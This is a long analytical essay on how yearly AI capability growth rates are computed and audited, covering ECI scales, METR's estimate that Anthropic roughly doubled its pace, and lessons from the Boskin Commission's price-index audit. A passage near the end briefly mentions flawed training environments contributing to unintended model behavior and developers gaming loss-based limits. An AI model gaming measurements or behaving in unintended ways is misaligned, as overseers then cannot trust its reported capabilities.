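Buyers want finished work rather than tokens. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the real cost of using AI may be rising even as tokens get cheaper. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The three versions range from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that token use per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those figures to every earlier month. A better index would require recording token use per task every month, starting now.

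### Abilities that nobody could buy before

For the best models of July 2026, the regression in effect estimates a January 2025 price by extending the line beyond the most capable model then on sale. Customers could not have bought models this capable at any price in January 2025. Hicks's reservation price would usually be higher than this estimate, so the index probably understates the gain from truly new abilities. Counting tokens instead of tasks causes an error in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

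Many new AI abilities have an earlier price, the fee people charged for the same work, but an index of AI services leaves it out. Suppose firms pay lawyers $500 each for 100 contract reviews a month. An AI model then learns to do them equally well for $5, and firms order 1,000. They save $49,500 on the first 100 reviews. The other 900 were worth less than $500 each to them but more than $5. If demand falls in a straight line between the two prices, those reviews bring a further gain of ½ × 900 × $495, or about $223,000. Firms are better off by about $272,000 a month, or roughly 54 times the $5,000 they pay for the service.

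In the statistics on AI services, the same event appears as $5,000 of new spending. A matched-model index ignores the new ability, and a hedonic index counts what it adds to benchmark scores. A compiler could instead start the price of a review at the lawyer's $500, as Nordhaus started the price of electric light from candles, and record a 99% fall to $5. This method works for jobs that people already sell and that a buyer can check. The result is sensitive to judgments about quality. If one AI review in ten needs a lawyer to redo it, the average cost is $55 and the fall is 89%.

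If no person could do a task at any fee, its price before AI could do it is guesswork until economists can estimate demand from customers who face different prices, as Hausman did. It is better to leave such abilities out of the yearly rate and list them beside it, with the date each first went on sale.

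## Turning the index into one yearly growth rate

After linking the scores into one series, the compiler still has to choose a unit for the growth rate, which models to include, which dates to cover and what shape of line to fit. These choices don't change any model's score, but each can change the growth rate a great deal.

### Points, percentages and doubling times

The percentage growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on the scale used. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, which is 9% of GPT-5's score of 150. On the index's first scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Epoch AI put the yearly gain of the best models at about 0.6 units, which is 23% of that score.

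Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the first scale and 20 points apart on the current one. This is enough to convert rates between the scales.

| | First scale | Current scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 2.65 | 150 |
| Yearly gain, models before reasoning | 0.27 | 6.4 |
| Yearly gain, reasoning models | 0.60 | 14.2 |
| Later gain as a share of GPT-5's score | 23% | 9% |
| Later gain divided by earlier gain | 2.2 | 2.2 |

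The percentage is meaningless because it depends on where Epoch AI put the zero. The ratio of the two gains is the same on both scales, because subtracting one score from another cancels a change of zero, and a change of unit multiplies both gains equally. It is therefore safer to report that reasoning models improve 2.2 times as fast than to report any percentage.

The ratio between two growth rates can change when the index is converted to a nonlinear scale. Suppose that every 5 index points double the time horizon, which was roughly the relation when the ECI came out. Suppose also that the horizon starts at 10 minutes and the index rises by 6 points a year for two years, then by 14 points a year for two more. The horizon reaches 53 minutes after two years and about 2,560 minutes after four. Progress in the later period was 2.3 times as fast in index points per year, but 59 times as fast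 in minutes gained per year. In minutes, the ratio is still 2.3 only between the rates immediately before and after the index speeds up.

Percentages do make sense for the time horizon itself, since minutes have a true zero. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update of the measure, METR's old estimate was a doubling every 7 months, or 3.3 times a year, and its estimate for recent models was about 3.5 months, or more than 10 times a year. The number of doublings per year has doubled, but the percentage growth rate has risen more than fourfold, from 228% to 977%, so it is better to compare doublings.

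A single model can also change the doubling time. In the data that Epoch AI took from METR, the horizon rose from 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is a doubling every 4.3 months. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The low end gives a doubling time of 6.7 months and the high end gives 2.8 months, so the yearly growth factor could be anywhere from 3 to 19.

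### The best model or the average one

Most published rates follow the best model at each date. Someone calculating a rate could instead average all the models released in a period, which is closer to what price statisticians do. Epoch AI's published scores can be used to compare the two methods for three Julys.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score so far | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 |
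| Average of that month's releases | 123.8 | 142.8 | 154.7 |
| Number of releases | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The best score rose by 17.5 points and then by 15.0. The average rose by 19.1 and then by only 11.8, largely because the releases of July 2026 included small, cheap models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scores 145. The average therefore depends on what companies choose to sell, and a year with many small releases can look like a slowdown.

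The best score avoids that problem but has two of its own. The first is that every score contains some error, and luck is more likely to have raised the highest score than the others. This effect tends to grow as companies release more models. The second is that the growth rate depends on whether the time since the last record is counted. Claude Fable 5 set a record on June 9, 2026, and no later model in Epoch AI's September data beat it. The best score rose by 14.9 points a year from the first reasoning model to Fable 5, but the rate falls to 13.1 if the twelve weeks from then to September 1 are included. Epoch AI fits its line only to models that set a record on release, so a period without records does not lower the slope until a new model breaks the record.

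Yearly rates are even less reliable over short windows. From April to October 2025, between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Pro, the best score rose at 7 points a year. From December 2025 to April 2026, between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose at 18 points a year. Epoch AI treats both periods as parts of one straight line.

### One line or two

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 rests mainly on the ECI. Epoch AI analyzed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two straight lines that meet at that date, then chose the date with the smallest squared errors. This put the break at April 8, 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

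Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers also used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Both favored two lines, the first by odds of about 13.5 to 1 and the second, which is stricter, by about 6 to 1. When the researchers resampled the records 2,000 times, the first criterion favored two lines in 90% of the samples and the second in about 80%.

That is decent evidence of a change, but its size and date are much less certain. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but the artificial data were denser than real records and had a clean break.

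The 2025 analysis did not test a smooth curve that bends upward, which can also look like two lines. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. These lines need not meet, so they allow for a one-time jump as well as a faster pace. Several curves that bend upward did almost as well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

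In Epoch AI's newest data, the trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 about 4.7 points above the line for older models, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the older pace. If the lines have to meet, as they did in the 2025 analysis, part of that jump is counted in the slopes.

The older line also depends heavily on GPT-4. It is based on ten record-setting models, and the newer line is based on thirteen. Nine of the ten came out between February 2024 and February 2025, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Without GPT-4, the older line rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 times to 1.3 times.

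Leaving GPT-4 out would be hard to justify, because no model beat it for a year. But its score is uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version released three months later scores four points lower. If the true score was 120.8, the earlier slope would be 8.8 points a year and the speed-up ratio would be 1.6. A compiler who publishes the ratio should publish this kind of check beside it.

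### Did the tests speed up instead of the models?

Some of the 2024 speed-up might come from the benchmarks. Many of those in use since then separate strong models more sharply than the older ones did. The ECI's fitted slopes allow for this, but if the fit makes the newer slopes too shallow, the index will overstate the speed-up.

A rise from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.77 in log-odds, which equals 18.5 points of capability if the slope is 0.15. If the slope is wrongly estimated as 0.10, the same gain becomes 27.7 points. Slope errors could explain the whole change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year only if the newer slopes were understated by almost half and the older ones were right. That seems unlikely, since many models took both kinds of test. An error a third of that size would be much harder to notice and would still inflate the growth rate enough to matter.

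The best evidence against this explanation comes from measures that do not use the ECI's tests. METR's time horizon compares models from before and after 2024 on one suite of tasks, and Epoch AI found a break in that measure too, in October 2024. The speed-up was only 40%, compared with 85% on the ECI. Growth in Epoch AI's mathematics index also sped up. The result held whether the researchers used only record-setters, the main numbered releases of three large companies, or the best score on each day.

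The main evidence against an acceleration is WeirdML, where one straight line fitted best, though it covers only a short period before reasoning models. The agreement among the other three measures is also weak evidence, because companies may have trained hard on the mathematics and programming these measures mostly cover. If so, the higher scores are real, but "AI progress doubled" describes them too broadly.

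The evidence favors a real speed-up in mathematics and programming. Some of the gap between 40% and 85% could come from a change in the tests or from the different scales, since one scale is the logarithm of task length and the other is a fitted ability. Nobody has yet shown how much other kinds of work sped up.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In November 2026 the question moved to a single company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their main evidence on speed was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, extended to unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures:

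| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

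The result also depends on where the trend line is allowed to change slope. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models, and estimated the speed-up with the break at different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimated pace after the break was 1.86 times the pace before it. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, raised the ratio to 4.28. Mythos is almost the only model after that second break, so the higher estimate mostly reflects one jump.

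In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) He argues that the internal models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That is still a faster pace, but a forecast based on it would be much lower, because a one-time jump does not repeat every year.

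The public ECI scores show a similar pattern. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 16.4 points a year from then until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Including Claude Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model released twelve days later, raises the second rate to 22.4 points a year, but that rate is based on only five record-setting Anthropic models.

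The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's pace changed only in late 2025, by a similar factor. He suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

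This would explain why the overall frontier has not doubled its pace twice, since OpenAI's models set most of the records after 2024 and Anthropic's faster pace only brought it level with OpenAI. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed, so the explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up that kind of training later. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace under either explanation, so the choice between them matters less for last year's growth rate than for next year's. A new training method may speed up progress only once, while help from AI could grow as the models improve.

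Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic also has a stake in the ratio, since its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. METR, in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the choice of baseline years can determine whether the estimate is above or below it.

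### The rates side by side

The brackets below show 90% intervals for the ECI and a 95% interval for Anthropic's index. The later rate for Anthropic, 29 points a year, is the slope of METR's trend line as dprkay reports it. The earlier rate is that slope divided by 1.9.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year (6 to 11) | 15.5 (13 to 18) | April 2024 | 1.85 (1.3 to 3.1) |
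| ECI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 | First reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's index, October 2026 | About 15 points a year | About 29 | October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR time horizon, models to 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.5 months | 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity, November 2026 | Fall of 0.022 a year | 0.156 | February 2026 | 7.1 |

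The trends in these measures change at different times because the measures cover different things. Reasoning models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, so OpenAI's loss fell slowly through 2024 and 2025 while the ECI was rising at its faster pace. Anthropic's index includes unreleased models from one company, so it can show a change months before the change appears in the best public models.

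The ratio of 7.1 is very different from the others, but ratios on two scales can't be compared if the relation between the scales is curved. A fall in log-perplexity of 0.022 a year means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year. A fall of 0.156 means that it rises by about 17%, but neither figure is a growth rate of capability.

It also rests on few models. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two lines to the 13 models that OpenAI has disclosed since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured them all on the same private text from its own codebase, so a change of test can't explain the break.

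A delay in pretraining might explain the steep slope since February. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the slope is steep because it includes progress that would otherwise have been spread over 2024 and 2025. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

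This does not explain why the capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use extra output. A model with a better pretrained base might gain less from writing at length before it answers, so its benchmark scores could rise less than expected from its loss. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

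Any forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. GPT-6.2 Astra has a log-perplexity of 0.761, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in a range whose upper end is 0.70. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the rate since February, or in almost three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right about the backlog, the time should be somewhere in between.

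## Auditing a published growth figure

Readers of a yearly growth figure for AI capability rarely have the data to recalculate it, but they can still ask where it might be wrong and by how much. In 1996, a panel of five economists led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University did this for the US consumer price index, estimating how far it overstated inflation and how much each source of error contributed.

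### The Boskin Commission

Social Security pensions rise each year with the consumer price index, and so do the income levels at which higher tax rates begin. In the mid-1990s slightly under a third of federal spending followed the index directly. If the index overstated inflation, the government was raising benefits and cutting taxes in real terms every year without a vote. The Senate Finance Committee appointed the panel in June 1995 to find out whether the index did overstate inflation.

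The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the Consumer Price Index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Over twelve years, that compounds to 14%. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that an error of this size would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

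The Brookings Institution's *Measuring inflation* compares the Commission's estimates with two later ones. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve produced the first in 2003. Brent Moulton, who had worked at US economic statistics agencies for 32 years, produced the second for *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018).

| Source of error (percentage points a year) | 1996 | 2003 | 2018 |
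|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers switch between categories, such as apples and bananas | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Buyers switch within a category, such as two kinds of apple | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Better and new products | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Buyers move to cheaper shops | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Errors in the spending weights | not estimated | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The Commission had no research budget, so it assembled these figures from other people's studies. The estimate for shoppers moving to cheaper shops started from a finding of 0.25 points a year for some food and fuel items. Economists judged that similar shifts affected about 40% of the index, which gives 0.1 points. For quality, the Commission divided the index into 27 categories and estimated each one separately. Eight got zero, medical services got 3.0 points a year, and appliances and electronic goods got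 5.6. Weighting the estimates by spending gave 0.6 points.

Robert Gordon, one of the Boskin Commission's five members, reports in *The Boskin Commission Report* (2006) that few critics disputed the substitution figures and that the quarrel was over quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, said the Commission had overlooked products that got worse and given too little credit for the adjustments the bureau already made. It also objected that nobody could turn such estimates into a mechanical monthly procedure. Other economists complained that the Commission's rough calculations applied research on one product to related products. The New York Review of Books reported that some thought the bureau might be overstating quality improvements by as much as the Commission thought it understated them. Jerry Hausman and William Nordhaus thought the Commission had been too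 cautious about the value of new products.

Gordon answers the charge of guesswork by arguing that leaving a category at zero is also a guess. Nobody will ever measure exactly how much the jet airplane was worth to travelers, but economists know its value was above zero.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted seven changes that BLS made to its methods between the Commission's report and June 1999 (*Consumer Price Index*, 2000). The most important came in January 1999, when BLS began to use geometric means within categories that cover about 61% of consumer spending, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points a year. BLS also began updating its weights every two years, after an earlier gap of eleven years. It adopted regressions for home computer prices, which lowered the measured change in those prices by about 6.5 points a year. Later regressions for other goods made little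 difference, and some raised measured inflation.

Despite all this, the total in the table has fallen by only a quarter. One reason is that the Commission underestimated switching between categories. It expected a chained index, which allows for this switching, to rise 0.15 points a year more slowly than the ordinary one. The chained index that BLS later published rose 0.38 points a year more slowly between 2000 and 2006, and the gap later averaged 0.26. Gordon also found errors in the other direction. The Commission thought that the index overstated the rise in rents by 0.25 points a year, but his own research found that it understated the rise by 0.46. He concluded that the right total for 1996 was 1.2 to 1.3. The Commission's overall estimate held up better than its parts because some of the mistakes cancelled.

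### The same table for an AI figure

The Commission could call its 1.1 points a bias because it was measuring against the cost of keeping the same standard of living. AI capability has no such agreed target, so for some rows below, an auditor can estimate only how much the figure changes between defensible choices.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the growth figure | Size | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
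| Scale | Either direction | No estimate of bias. One index grew 20% a year in scores and 66% in odds | Recalculate on another scale |
| Weights | Too high for paid work as a whole, if coding and mathematics fill the basket | No estimate for a published index | Apply wage weights and usage weights |
| Substitution | Too high if a plain average hides weak fields that hold back the work | No estimate | Use geometric and harmonic means |
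| Linking | Too high if developers tuned their models to the old tests | In one case, the choice of link put a new model 5% to 14% ahead of an earlier one | Change the linking models, or run the same models on both versions |
| Contamination | Probably too high, since newer models have had more chance to see the questions | Estimated only for a price index: 0.17 to 0.51 a year in logs | Drop the suspect tests and refit |
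| Abilities not covered | Too low if AI gains abilities that no test covers, too high if untested fields lag | No estimate | List the untested fields and sample tasks from them |

The contamination figure comes from the audit in *The Price of Intelligence*. Removing six suspect tests slowed the estimated fall in prices but barely changed the models' ranking.

Gordon's argument about zeros applies to the three rows with no estimate. A compiler who publishes a growth rate with an interval that reflects only noise in the scores is treating the errors in those rows as zero. METR did better in its study of Anthropic by publishing both the statistical interval and the range of results from other ways of analyzing the data.

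### An audit of the three-field figure

Suppose a company announces that AI capability doubled last year. An auditor should first ask for the basket and the weights. The company replies that task lengths quadrupled in coding, doubled in data analysis and stayed the same in visual work, and that it averaged these growth factors using a geometric mean with equal weights. If it can't or won't disclose this much, nobody can audit the figure, and readers should put little trust in it.

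The next step is to recalculate the figure with two other sets of weights, such as the wage and usage weights from the earlier example. Changing the formula at the same time takes little extra work.

| Weights (coding, data analysis, visual work) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (20%, 30%, 50%) | 90% | 62% | 43% |
| Equal | 133% | 100% | 71% |
| Usage (70%, 25%, 5%) | 235% | 214% | 186% |

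The next step is to change the scale. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon goes with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks that a model completes. If the same holds in all three fields, and models began the year completing half the tasks in each, the equally weighted average rises from 50% to 56%, which is growth of 12%. The same models "doubled" when the company measured task length. The change of scale does not affect the order of the three fields or the finding that models did not improve at visual work.

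The next step is to drop the anchors, the tests that join this year's scores to last year's. Suppose some coding questions had leaked, and without them coding improved threefold instead of fourfold. With geometric means, growth falls from 100% to 82% under equal weights, from 62% to 53% under wage weights and from 214% to 157% under usage weights. The drop under usage weights is about six times as many points as the drop under wage weights. The Commission could add its errors together because each was small and roughly independent of the others. Here the effect of the leak depends on the weights, so an auditor has to recalculate the whole index for each combination of weights and anchors.

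Shifting the time window can change the growth figure more than any of this. In the second year of the earlier example, task lengths increased eightfold in visual work and did not change elsewhere.

| Weights | First year | Second year | Yearly rate over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 62% | 183% | 114% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Usage | 214% | 11% | 87% |

Usage weights give the fastest growth in the first year and the slowest over the two years together. The choice of weights also determines whether progress appears to speed up. Doublings a year rise from 0.7 to 1.5 with wage weights, stay the same with equal weights, and fall almost to zero with usage weights.

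The last step is to report the spread. The first-year variants run from 40% (wage weights, harmonic mean, leaked tests removed) to 235%, which is too wide to be useful, mainly because it mixes answers to different questions. A reader interested in paid work can keep only the variants with wage weights, which leaves a range of 40% to 90%. That reader could act on "about 60%, and between 40% and 90% depending on the formula and on whether the coding tests leaked." This range is not a confidence interval, because the variants are choices and not random draws, and it leaves out noise in the scores.

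With this many variants, an auditor can find support for almost any view, so it is best to choose which ones to use before calculating anything. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this in *Frontier Lag*, which measured how far academic studies of AI lag behind the best models. They preregistered the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as their main scale and two other rankings as checks. The typical study had tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available. Among the 746 studies that stated when they ran their tests, the gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large.

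Another quick check is to run the rate backwards, as Gordon did with the price index. If the index had overstated inflation by 1.5 points a year since 1569, when the painter Pieter Brueghel the Elder died, a typical person then would have lived on $5.60 a year in today's money, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Brueghel painted well-fed people in solid houses, so the error can't always have been so large. This led Gordon to look for periods when the index had understated inflation, and he found them in clothing and rents.

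The same test works on METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. If the horizon had always doubled every 3.5 months, GPT-2's would have been about two thousandths of a second in February 2019. METR's estimates for GPT-2 range from half a second to 3 seconds. A doubling every 7 months gives about 6 seconds, which is much closer. The faster rate can describe only a recent period, and anyone who quotes it should say when that period began.

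### When a rule depends on the number

Pensioners gain when the consumer price index overstates inflation, but they don't set the prices in it. AI companies, by contrast, train the models, choose which tests to prepare for and often report the scores themselves. A company selling a model wants a high figure, while one near an agreed limit would want a low one.

OpenAI's proposal for common limits, which rests partly on pretraining loss, has already drawn objections of this kind. Kaplan warns that developers could easily make their loss look worse. He also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). He considers that riskier because it may be more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence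 that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

Kaplan works for a company that the limit would bind, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The problem is again substitution. When coffee becomes expensive, people drink tea, and when a rule discourages one kind of training, developers do more of another. A limit on a composite index would have the same weakness wherever the basket has gaps. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has yet worked out what pacing AI would involve, so policymakers in a hurry may adopt a flawed version.

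The form of the rule also matters. The Commission pointed out that a steady error of one point affects the level of inflation more than its changes. If the index shows inflation rising from 3% to 5%, it probably really rose from 2% to 4%. The index gets the two-point increase right, but it gives a ratio of about 1.7 between the two rates instead of 2.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold as a ratio, at twice the earlier pace of progress. The company's own index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If tuning to the tests had added 3 points a year throughout, the true rates would be 12 and 26, and the ratio would be more than 2.1. A constant error can therefore put the measured ratio on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit.

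Revisions are the other difficulty. BLS never revises the monthly consumer price index, so past errors remain in it. In 1985 the bureau improved how the index used for Social Security measures homeowners' costs, replacing house prices and mortgage rates with rents. It did not recalculate the earlier years, so the level of the index stayed 4.7% too high, which kept pensions too high. The Treasury estimated that the decision not to recalculate had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, much of it interest.

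The Commission proposed two indexes, a monthly one that is never revised and a yearly one that BLS would keep correcting as better data and methods became available. BLS did not follow this plan exactly, but it now publishes the chained index, which it does revise, and a research series that applies later improvements in method to figures back to 1978.

The choice of index for each rule remained political. Even before the Commission reported, a plan to trim the yearly rise in benefits by half a percentage point had won 46 votes in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress*. The retirees' organization AARP then lobbied hard against any cut. In 2017 Congress tied income tax brackets to the chained index, which rises more slowly, but Social Security stayed on an older index.

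AI rules would need a similar pair of series, one frozen and one revised. Epoch AI refits all its scores together, which suits research. Under a binding limit, though, a company could be in breach one day and cleared the next because someone else's results were added. A rule could instead specify a frozen version, with its basket of benchmarks, reference models and date, and use the revised series to check whether the frozen one still makes sense.

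### Who compiles the index

| Index | Compiler | What happens to old figures | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | Government agency | Never revised. Separate research series | Official reviews in 1996, 2000 and 2002 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Research group | Any refit can change them | Published scores and method |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Company | Numbered versions on separate scales | Published weights and version history |
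| Anthropic's version of the ECI | The company whose models it measures | Not comparable with the public index | An evaluator whose report Anthropic could redact |

The price index contained errors even though BLS was independent. A formula that BLS introduced in 1978 overstated inflation by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, and nobody noticed for fifteen years. But Marshall Reinsdorf, who worked for the bureau, found the error and presented it publicly in 1993. The bureau also announces changes in method in advance. In April 1998, for example, it said it would adopt geometric means the following January and published estimates of the effect, so readers could subtract that effect from the change in measured inflation.

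Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index an independent product that builds on research done with outside support. Its revision policy is looser than a statistical office's. Replying to a comment about the launch, Epoch AI described keeping Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as the "rough plan". It also planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks and see how the scores change. Anyone with a browser could then do the first half of an audit, though the audit of 1996 did not depend on a statistical office offering such a tool.

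Anthropic's index is the hardest to check. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the research group. METR could examine the index only under an agreement that let Anthropic remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern when the subject is the speed of AI research. Globaia reports METR's own conclusion that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

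More auditors would help a little. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access as its internal risk teams, but they would still depend on the company for that access. The Boskin Commission recommended that Congress set up a permanent, rotating committee of experts to review the price index every three years or so. An AI index would need more frequent reviews, since Artificial Analysis changed its basket five times in ten months.
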